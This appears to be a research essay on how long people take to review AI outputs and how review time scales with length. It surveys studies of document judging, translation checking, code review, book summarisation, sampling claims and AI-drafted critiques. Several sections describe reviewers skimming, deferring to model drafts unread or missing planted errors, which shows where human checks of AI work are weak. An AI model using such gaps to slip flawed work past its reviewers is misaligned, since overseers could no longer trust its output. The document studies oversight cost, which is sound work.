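The most useful evidence comes from studies that time people on many items of different lengths using the same procedure. In *Is relevance hard work?*, Villa and Halvey (2013) had 49 people decide whether documents were relevant to a search topic. The researchers sorted the documents by word count, split them into three equal groups and picked documents near the median of each. People took an average of 63 seconds to judge a small document, 87 for a medium one and 146 for a large one. They were no less accurate on large documents (79%) than on small (78%) or medium ones (75%).

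Villa and Halvey don't give the word counts, so we can't calculate b. If the large documents had four times as many words as the small ones, b would be 0.60 with no fixed time per document and 0.77 with a fixed 20 seconds per document.

*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) reports a formula from Smucker and Clarke's 2012 user study of the same kind of task. The time in seconds is 0.018 times the number of words, plus 7.8. Leaving out the fixed 7.8 seconds, that is about 3,300 words a minute, or 14 times the average reading speed, so people must have skimmed. The formula assumes that time grows linearly with length, so it isn't evidence that b is 1.

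Checking translations is closer to reviewing, because it requires looking for errors. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan, 2024), 21 professional translators marked errors in German translations of English text and scored each segment. The segments averaged 18 words and took 58 seconds each, or 52 when an AI system had marked likely errors in advance.

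The correlation between a segment's word count and the time it took was 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the marking procedure, so length explained 3–9% of the variation in time. Even with such a weak correlation, b could still be well above 0, because time can grow in proportion to length on average and still vary a lot between segments. But reading 18 words and their translation takes only about nine seconds at an average pace, so the translators must have spent most of the minute on other things, such as weighing possible errors and choosing a score.

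Segments from longer documents took slightly less time each, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.17. Zouhar and colleagues think this is because the translators switched subjects less often. If so, the time for a whole document grows a little more slowly than its length.

Length seems to matter more when people correct translations than when they only judge them. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), long sentences from TED talks took six times as long to edit as short ones, and length accounted for more of the variation in time than differences between editors did. This implies an exponent b of 1 if the long sentences had six times as many words as the short ones, or 1.6 if they had three times as many. *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021) also found that longer segments took more time and more keystrokes.

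*QE4PE* (2025) shows that length is a poor predictor of how long a single review takes. Output length was one of the two main factors in its statistical model of editing times. The model explained 93% of the variation when it included which translator was editing and which segment they were editing, and 41% when it did not.

In *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction* (2018), marking up a clinical note took seven to eight minutes on average, and the note's length was the strongest predictor of the time. In *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents*, Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2023) timed people extracting facts from documents about criminal cases. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of words when people read the documents themselves, but stayed constant at under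 four minutes when software picked out the relevant passages. With the software, people read about the same amount of text however long the document was, though they may never see a fact that the software missed.

Reviews can take very long even when review time grows only linearly with length. Butcher and colleagues mention an earlier project in which a forensic psychologist needed over 600 hours to annotate 24 online chats, or about 25 hours per chat. The psychologist had to consider ten kinds of behaviour for each of the offender's messages.

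I think a b of about 1 is the best starting assumption for reading and checking text item by item. But most items in these studies take seconds or minutes to review, so they are weak evidence about outputs that take days. Checks between distant parts would push b above 1, and these items involve few of them.

### Why code logs don't settle the question

SmartBear assumes that b is 1 when it advises managers to budget five hours for a 1,000-line change if the usual rate is 200 lines an hour. By contrast, *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes a guide for Chromium browser contributors as saying that review time often grows "exponentially" with the size of a change. The claim is anecdotal and can't be literally true over a wide range of sizes. If 100 lines took ten minutes and every further 100 lines doubled the time, 1,000 lines would take 85 hours. "Exponentially"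 may just mean that b is above 1.

The relationship is much weaker in logs of real code reviews. *DeputyDev* (2025) found correlations of 0.004, 0.052 and 0.095 between the number of changed lines and review time in three groups of pull requests. Even in the group with the highest correlation, the number of changed lines accounts for less than 1% of the variation in review time. But it's unclear whether these times include waiting, which could hide the effect of length even if b is exactly 1.

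*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) points out that earlier studies of calendar time conflict. A study of one GitHub project found that size had a significant effect on review time. Another, of 97,463 pull requests in 30 projects, found signs of a relationship but couldn't establish that more lines meant a longer wait. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a study of the Linux kernel in which larger patches took longer to review but not longer to reach the code base. This helps explain the conflict, since the result depends on which of those two times researchers measure.

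*An Empirical Study on the Amount of Changes Required for Merge Request* (2025) reports higher correlations, of 0.42 to 0.48, between calendar time and the number of lines that authors changed during the review, which is a measure of rework rather than of the size of the change under review.

### Why a line through all the studies would mislead

The table below collects the main review times for the different kinds of output. A dash means there is no usable figure.

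| Output | Length | Active review time | Production time | Review ratio | Timing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of short stories | 1,070 words | 5.2 min | – | – | Software log |
| Three research reports, ranked | – | 45–50 min | – | – | Reported average |
| Three research reports, with claim checks | – | 90 min | – | – | Reported average |
| GDPval task | Mixed files | 109 min | 404 min | 0.27 | Log for review, self-reports for production |
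| PaperBench replication | 416 rubric items | Tens of hours | Over 48 hours | – | Rough figure |
| Fix in METR's repository, maintainers | – | 3.5 min | 5–20 min | 0.18–0.70 | Timed by METR |
| Code change at the speed advised after the Cisco study | 300 lines | 36–60 min | – | – | Rate based on browser activity |
| TRAIL trace, GAIA | 8.3 steps | 30 min, or 110 with checks | – | – | Probably estimates |
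| TRAIL trace, SWE-bench | 32.6 steps | 40 min, or 120 with checks | 33 min, on other issues | 1.2 or 3.6 | Probably estimates for review, timed production |
| Who&When run | 22.2 steps | 27.5 min | – | – | Self-recorded |
| LongRCA Bench run | 156 steps | 30–40 min | – | – | Reported typical range |

The last two rows may not give a reliable value of b, although both report the time to find the decisive error in a failed run. The runs in LongRCA Bench are seven times as long as those in the other row, but reviewing one takes only about 1.3 times as long if we use 35 minutes. That gives a b of 0.12, which would mean that doubling the length of a run adds 9% to the review time.

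This number is almost useless because the LongRCA Bench annotators had AI-written summaries to guide them, while the Who&When experts did much of their checking outside the log. That difference in procedure could easily have produced this number even if the true b is 1.

The two rows for research reports show how much procedure matters even without a difference in length.

Budgets probably also affect the times in the table. Many reviews took between half an hour and two hours, although the outputs ranged from a few steps to a full day's work. Researchers with a fixed budget often simplify the procedure or leave out the longest items, as the Who&When team did with the longest logs. A line fitted to the table would then partly reflect how much researchers can afford to spend on each item.

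Review time may also grow differently with length than with production time. The review ratio stays constant only if review time grows in proportion to production time. An agent could spend the equivalent of 200 hours on an experiment and submit a ten-page report. Reading the report would take no longer than reading any other ten pages, but checking the experiment might take days.

### Difficulty at the same length

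Two outputs of the same length can take very different amounts of time to review. Unfamiliar material takes longer because the reviewer has to learn the background first, and each check is slower. METR's outside contractors, for example, took 2.3 times as long as the maintainers to score solutions. Differences between people can be even larger when nobody has special knowledge. Among the seven students who compared short stories, the slowest had a median time almost four times that of the fastest.

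Changes with the same number of lines can also differ in how much there is to understand. In SmartBear's example, a change to one line in each of 100 files may just rename something, which a reviewer can confirm with a quick scan, while a change to 100 lines in a single file may contain several new functions that need close attention. A change takes two to five times as long to review at the rate SmartBear suggests for complex code as at its general rates.

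Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does. *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes* (AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen, 2022) compared 5,505 reviews of refactoring with the same number of other reviews from the OpenStack project. The refactoring reviews took longer and led to more discussion. A likely reason is that the reviewer has to confirm that the code still behaves the same everywhere it is used. But these are calendar times, so part of the difference could be time spent waiting.

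Review time depends heavily on whether the reviewer can run the result. If an agent has written a faster sorting program, the reviewer can test it on a million random lists in a few minutes without reading the code. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) notes that proofs written in ordinary language still need manual inspection. The reviewer of a 20-page proof has to reason through every step, and one false step can invalidate the rest. Running a program isn't always enough, since METR's maintainers rejected many code changes that had passed automated tests.

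*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues from theory that checking becomes expensive when feedback is slow and experts are scarce. For example, nobody can test a ten-year investment plan by waiting for the result, so an expert has to judge the reasoning now. A more expensive reviewer doesn't always mean a longer or costlier review, since an expert who charges four times as much per hour but finishes in a quarter of the time costs the same.

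Review time can also rise when neither the length nor the difficulty has changed. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it had the label, yet they didn't read it any more thoroughly, judging by how far their eyes jumped between fixations. (Shorter jumps suggest closer reading.)

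Harder judgments don't always take longer, so review times alone can fail to show which judgments were difficult. Villa and Halvey's participants got 68% of the merely relevant documents right, compared with 81% of the irrelevant ones and 83% of the highly relevant ones. They also found the merely relevant documents more demanding, but judged them in 95 seconds, slightly less than the 101 seconds for the other two groups.

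### Stopping at the first serious error

A reviewer who only has to accept or reject an output can stop at the first serious error. A good output has no such error, so the reviewer has to check all of it.

Suppose a report makes n claims, each with an independent chance p of containing a serious error. A reviewer who notices every serious error and stops at the first one will check an expected (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p claims. The table shows the expected time at two minutes per claim.

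| Chance of a serious error per claim | 120 claims | 240 claims | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 min | 40 min | 0.00 |
| 1% | 140 min | 182 min | 0.38 |
| 0% | 240 min | 480 min | 1.00 |

If each claim has a 5% chance of error, a reviewer who stops at the first error nearly always finds one long before the end, so the length of the report barely affects the review time. If there are no errors, the review time doubles when the length doubles. As AI systems improve, reviews could therefore take longer, and review time could grow faster with length, even if each check takes as long as before. A developer who measured review times on a weak model's output would underestimate how long it takes to review a strong model's output.

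Real errors tend to cluster, and reviewers miss some of them. A reviewer who notices only half the errors will read for longer, as if the report had half as many, and will sometimes accept it. Stopping early also isn't possible if the reviewer has to list every error or repair the output, so it no longer saves time.

Translation studies fit this last point, since editors can't stop at the first mistake. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021), editing time across all the systems was 0.044 seconds per word longer for each extra point on BLEU, a score for how closely a machine translation matches a human one. In Zouhar and colleagues' data, the score a translation received hardly correlated with the time it took (−0.03 to −0.08).

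### When time levels off and coverage falls

Measured review times can also stop growing because people stop reading. Suppose reviewers read 238 words a minute and spend at most ten minutes on each document. They finish a 2,000-word document in 8.4 minutes. They spend the full ten minutes on both a 4,000-word and an 8,000-word document, reading 60% of the first and 30% of the second. The recorded b between those two documents is 0, although reading all of the longer one would have taken twice as long as reading all of the shorter one.

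Khojah and colleagues also allowed up to ten minutes per file. Their files averaged 77 lines, so participants had to read at least 460 lines an hour to finish an average file in time. At 300 lines an hour, it would have taken them 15 minutes. The researchers had planted faults in the code to make it realistic but didn't measure how many of them participants found, so we don't know whether the faster pace made people miss more.

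A cap on the timer can lower average times, but it is less of a problem if researchers report medians. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* mentions a ten-minute cap on the time for each pair of stories. The slowest student's median was seven minutes, so the cap did not change it.

A fixed fee works like a soft time limit. A reviewer who gets $15 per report and wants to earn $30 an hour has to stop after 30 minutes, whether the report has 5,000 words or 50,000. *Relevance and Effort* describes how trained judges may spend a long time searching a complex document, while ordinary search engine users tend to give up if they don't see something useful quickly. Times from paid, trained annotators may therefore be longer than ordinary users will spend reviewing AI output.

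In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges saw two texts and had to decide which one was human. In 76.3% of cases, they decided without expanding either document. The fastest quarter of judgments took under 10.6 seconds and were split almost evenly between the two kinds of text, as they would be if the judges were guessing.

Even professionals overlook errors in short texts. Zouhar and colleagues replaced part of some translations with nonsense to check whether the translators were paying attention. Translators working without AI suggestions marked the nonsense only 56% of the time. Since they can miss an absurd phrase in a single sentence, we shouldn't assume that someone who spent three hours on a report read all of it properly.

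Fatigue is harder to detect, because people can speed up either when they tire or when they get better at the task, and times alone don't show which happened. The translators in Zouhar and colleagues' study got faster as they worked, mostly over the first 15% of the segments. With AI suggestions, they made about as many corrections at the end as at the beginning, which suggests they had learned the task and weren't just skipping more. For code, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research in which time pressure led to hasty inspections and missed defects.

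### METR's tabletop exercise

Nobody has published review times for outputs that represent weeks of work. Kwa, lead author on METR's original time-horizon study, ran and described a two-hour game in which three METR researchers imagined working with such outputs. They played themselves, with their current projects, but pretended to have AI agents with a time horizon of about 200 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the best real systems in February 2026.

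The players simulated two days in four turns. In each turn, they had ten minutes to record in a shared spreadsheet what they and their agents did over five hours. Kwa decided how well the agents did on work that is hard to verify. The agents were supposed to succeed 80% of the time on well-defined 40-hour tasks.

Afterwards, most participants guessed that they had worked three to five times as fast as with the AI systems of February 2026. Kwa calculated that if a 17-fold longer horizon makes people three times as fast, speed is proportional to the horizon raised to the power of ln 3/ln 17, or 0.39. If it makes them five times as fast, the exponent would be 0.57.

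This exponent describes the gain in speed, not review time. Converting one into the other requires the strong assumptions that people spend all their time reviewing and that agents always work on tasks as long as their horizon. Under those assumptions, if people get three times as much done while tasks become 17 times as long, each review must take 17/3, or 5.7, times as long. Review time then grows with task length to the power of 1 − 0.39, or 0.61. The fivefold guess gives an exponent of 0.43.

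But the players also spent time setting goals and waiting for other people. In Kwa's sketch of a future project, the agents' work takes about eight hours of a 42-day schedule. Someone spends two days looking at completed tasks, and an outside AI company takes 14 days to review the findings. The reviews behind a threefold gain could therefore be faster or slower than the calculation implies, depending on how much of the time is spent on review.

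More importantly, the agents' work existed only as entries in a spreadsheet, so the players had nothing to review and never had to find a subtle mistake in 200 hours of analysis. Kwa warns against putting much weight on the number, because the players may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done. Even without real work to review, one player found on the second simulated day that just understanding what the others' agents had built took up all his time.

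METR had already said that a real measurement would require researchers to record how long people spend on prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves, for tasks of different lengths and AI systems with different horizons. It also expects that doubling the horizon won't halve the human work, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways. If so, each remaining failure would take longer to review, and the guesses from the game would be too optimistic.

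## Procedures and tools that change review time

Reviewers can split a long output into parts, check only some of it, or start from an AI model's draft. Most trials that timed people with and without such help found no clear saving in active review time, although some found better judgments. The larger reported savings come from studies that gave people less to do or measured calendar time instead of active time.

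### Splitting a code change

Splitting a code change by purpose could save review time if mixed changes are harder to understand, even though the number of lines to read stays the same. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* tested this with 28 professional developers and students, who reviewed a change of about 100 lines to a small arcade game. The change gave one enemy new behaviour and moved code shared by all the enemies into one place. Half the participants received the change as one pull request, and half received a separate pull request for each purpose. The researchers had planted three defects, so each group of 14 could make at most 42 correct finds.

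| | One mixed change | Two separate changes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median active review time | 13.9 min | 12.7 min | 0.66 |
| Defects found | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |

Splitting the change didn't clearly save time or help people find defects, but individual times varied so much that the experiment could have missed a large effect. The reported spread suggests that the true difference in average time could be anywhere from five and a half minutes saved to nearly four lost. The reduction in false alarms would spare authors some pointless work, but it is based on seven comments, and the researchers ran several tests without correcting for their number. The change was also much shorter than the 200 to 400 lines that guides recommend reading at a time, so the experiment provides little evidence about very large changes.

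Splitting should save time when a reviewer would otherwise compare distant parts, but only because the reviewer no longer makes those comparisons. In the earlier example, a 20-section report took 390 minutes to review, including one minute to compare each pair of sections. Reviewing each half separately takes 145 minutes, or 290 in total. The 100 minutes saved would have been spent comparing the 100 pairs with one section in each half, so the reviewer could miss a contradiction between sections 3 and 17.

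### Judging a book from summaries of its parts

The same trade-off appeared when OpenAI trained a model to summarise novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), a version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At each stage, people compared alternative summaries, judging them only against the text the model had just summarised, so they didn't have to read the book.

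People took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and more than another hour to write a summary, over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. For a single passage, they needed about 2.5 minutes to read it and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. Wu and colleagues usually asked for three comparisons per passage so that people had to read it only once, which cut the time per comparison from about 4 minutes to 1.8. The three comparisons were usually among the same three summaries, so they provided slightly less information than three unrelated ones.

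The 50-fold difference applies to collecting one judgment for training, and checking a whole book this way would probably save no time. At 238 words a minute, a person reads about 600 words in 2.5 minutes, so a 100,000-word novel would have roughly 170 passages. Making one comparison for each passage would take about 11 hours, compared with seven hours to read the novel. The reviewer would still have to judge the higher-level summaries.

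Ratings of the individual steps also overstated the quality of the finished summaries. When two people read each of 40 new books and rated its summary in the final test, the ratings were much lower, because errors had added up from one stage to the next. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The model summarised this as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was an invitation to dance. A reviewer who saw only that passage could easily have accepted the mistake.

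### Checking a sample

Reviewers can also reduce their work by checking only some of an output's claims. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LongEval* on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical papers. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. They split each summary into short units, often single clauses, and three people judged whether the source supported each unit. A summary's score was the share of supported units.

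Judging every unit gave more consistent scores than rating the summary as a whole. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between people's scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the papers.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if each person had judged a different random half of the units. About 89–95% of pairs of summaries kept the order they had under the full scores (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89). The standard deviation between people rose by 30–40%, but for the stories it was still about half that of overall ratings. For the papers, overall ratings were more consistent than unit scores once people judged 30% of the units or fewer.

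The correlation is somewhat inflated because the half-sample reused judgments that were also part of the full score. Nobody was timed judging only half the units. Doing so would save less than half the time, because nearly all of the annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first. Reading the average story takes 22 minutes at 238 words a minute. If a summary has 24 units and each takes 41 seconds, judging them all adds about 17 minutes. Checking half the units would then cut the total from 39 minutes to 30, a saving of about a fifth.

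Sampling is also risky when errors are rare. If only one of the 24 units is wrong, checking a random half misses it half the time. Krishna and colleagues were less worried about this because the summaries they studied had many errors, but that reason weakens as AI systems improve. Newer studies, such as Hwang and colleagues' work on research reports, also use samples but don't necessarily measure what the samples miss.

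Krishna and colleagues also tested whether highlighting relevant sentences in the source made checking faster. They planted errors in 50 of 100 summary units and timed people checking them with no highlights, with highlights chosen by software, and with highlights the researchers chose by hand.

| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per unit | Median time for the first five units |
|---|---|---|---|
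| None | 93% | 41 s | 116 s each |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 48 s | 85 s each |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 40 s | 60 s each |

Highlights saved time only until people knew the source. After that, people could often find the right place from memory or with a keyword search. Highlights might therefore help most when someone checks a few claims in an unfamiliar document, although a person who relies on them without reading the source could miss context.

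### AI comments and fixes in code review

In July 2023, Google gave a random half of its developers an AI tool that posts comments about coding practices during code review. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no statistically significant change in the total duration of reviews, the time people actively spent on them, or the number of rounds of comments.

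Tufano and colleagues got a similar result in their controlled experiment. Giving reviewers an automatically generated review at the start saved them no time, and their review times varied more than without one. The researchers suggest this was partly because some generated reviews listed no problems while one listed 14, and partly because people differed in how much they trusted the reviews.

At Meta, an AI tool that writes code changes to address reviewers' comments made reviews slower in one trial. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes two randomised trials of the tool from late 2024. In the first, both authors and reviewers saw the suggested fixes. Reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at each code change, which would add 80 seconds to a 20-minute review. Changes also spent 5.5% longer waiting for review or under review.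 Reviewers said they felt they had to check the AI's fix as well as the author's code.

Meta then collapsed the fixes on the reviewer's screen, so reviewers saw them only if they expanded them. Authors still saw the fixes and accepted them about as often as before, for roughly 11% of the comments that called for a fix. In a second trial, viewing time rose by 1.2%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). But that p-value implies a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the trial doesn't quite rule out a slowdown as large as the original one. Collapsing the fixes also leaves the author to check them, and the trials didn't measure whether reviewers missed more bugs in either version.

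### A trial with a 23% shorter average review

Time savings were much larger in a trial of *DeputyDev*, an AI reviewer that the Indian healthcare company TATA 1mg built for its own developers. For a month in 2024, the company divided pull requests into three groups. DeputyDev commented on those in one group, and the other two served as controls.

| Group | Pull requests | Mean review time | Median review time |
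|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 | 244 | 240 hours | 46 minutes |
| Control 2 | 238 | 278 hours | 47 minutes |
| With DeputyDev | 239 | 198 hours | 25 minutes |

Mean review time with DeputyDev was 17% lower than in one control group and 29% lower than in the other. *Intuition to Evidence* (Kumar, Khare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 23% reduction from the trial, which is the average of the two. It also cites a 40% reduction in time per line, consistent with the reductions of 42% and 39% against the two control groups.

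The means are uncertain. The two control groups' means differ by 39 hours even though neither group had AI reviews, and the mean with DeputyDev is only 42 hours below the nearer control mean. The medians are more convincing, since the two control medians nearly match and the median with DeputyDev is almost half as long.

But these are almost certainly calendar times. The pull requests averaged 69 to 82 changed lines, which take about a quarter of an hour to read at 300 lines an hour, so most of the 198-hour mean must be waiting. The researchers attribute much of the saving to authors getting comments immediately instead of waiting for a person to start, which doesn't show that human reviewers spent less time reading.

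The trial is also a poor guide to long reviews. The researchers excluded the largest quarter of pull requests. For pull requests of 201–500 lines, the time per line was twice that of one control group and 8% less than that of the other. The researchers didn't measure whether reviewers found more or fewer bugs.

Kumar and colleagues report that the company's review cycle later shortened by 31.8% from one six-month period to the next. They call the earlier period a pre-deployment baseline, but their timeline shows that the AI reviewer was already active then. Developers may have used it more over time. The company also introduced an AI tool for writing code at the start of the later period. Without a control group, we can't separate these effects from anything else that changed.

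### Starting from a model's draft

An AI model can also draft the whole judgment for a person to correct. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. The researchers paid people to insert subtle bugs into the code, and CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than contractors reviewing the code did. The contractors had a median of five years of Python experience and took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique.

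In another condition, the contractors started with CriticGPT's critique already filled in. They often kept or deleted its comments, but less often edited them or added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone. They also described fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT's own critiques, so the contractors caught at least some of its mistakes. McAleese and colleagues present this as a gain in quality and don't claim that the prefilled critique saved time.

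In an experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, translators were about 10% faster when an AI system had marked likely errors.

Researchers now also use drafts to label agent runs. *Failure as a Process* had two people review labels that a model had drafted for 1,794 runs, with more than 63,000 steps in total. The researchers considered labelling the runs without AI too expensive, but they did not compare how long people took with and without a draft. The reviewers still had to read every run in full, so a draft could save them time only on searching for the error and writing it up.

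### Do reviewers just accept the draft?

A draft could also save time simply because people accept it without checking. There is some evidence that people defer to models. The experts in Hwang and colleagues' study rarely kept their own answers after seeing conflicting ones from a model.

Two reviewers who saw the same draft can agree often because both accepted it unread. Suppose that without a draft they would name the same faulty step in 40% of runs, and each would match the draft's answer in 30%. If each independently accepts the draft unread in 80% of runs, their agreement rises to 75%, though they are no better at finding errors.

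*CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that reviewers were doing their own work. It covers 204 failed runs in which AI agents operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. An AI debugger proposed an explanation for each failure. Two annotators then checked the screenshots and actions, and recorded their answers separately before discussing them. They named the same step in 85.8% of runs.

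This is more reassuring because the annotators often disagreed with the AI. When the researchers tested their debugger with several models, it named the same step as the final human label in only 20–47% of runs. If the proposals the annotators saw were about as good, the annotators can't have accepted many more than half of them unread. By comparison, each person's answers in the example above would match the draft in 86% of runs. The two annotators still saw the same proposals, so their labels were not fully independent.

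Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the diagnoses helped fix the failures. They restarted 144 failed runs shortly before the error. The agent completed 46 tasks when given the human diagnosis, 41 with the AI's diagnosis and 20 with none. The human diagnoses led to only five more successes than the AI's, even though people and the AI usually named different steps. An agent can probably recover from several different points in a run, so someone who only wants to repair the result may not need to spend much time correcting the exact step named in the draft.

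*Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling tool in which a model answers the same questions as the human annotator. The tool records which of them gave each final answer. This shows how often people keep the model's suggestions, but a high rate could mean either that the suggestions are good or that the reviewers are careless. The developers' test compared two AI models with each other, so it doesn't show whether the tool saves people time or makes their labels more accurate.

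Tufano and colleagues suggest complementing a manual review with an automated one at the end. The reviewer then forms an opinion before seeing the AI's, which avoids the problem but gives up most of the potential time saving.

A less time-consuming safeguard is to have someone label a random sample without seeing the draft. *Failure as a Process* includes 1,184 failed runs, so a 10% sample would be 118 runs. At the 30 to 40 minutes that TRAIL's annotators needed for a first pass, this would take 59 to 79 hours. If labels made with the draft matched it much more often than labels made without it, the draft was probably influencing people. Timing both groups would also show how much time the draft saved.
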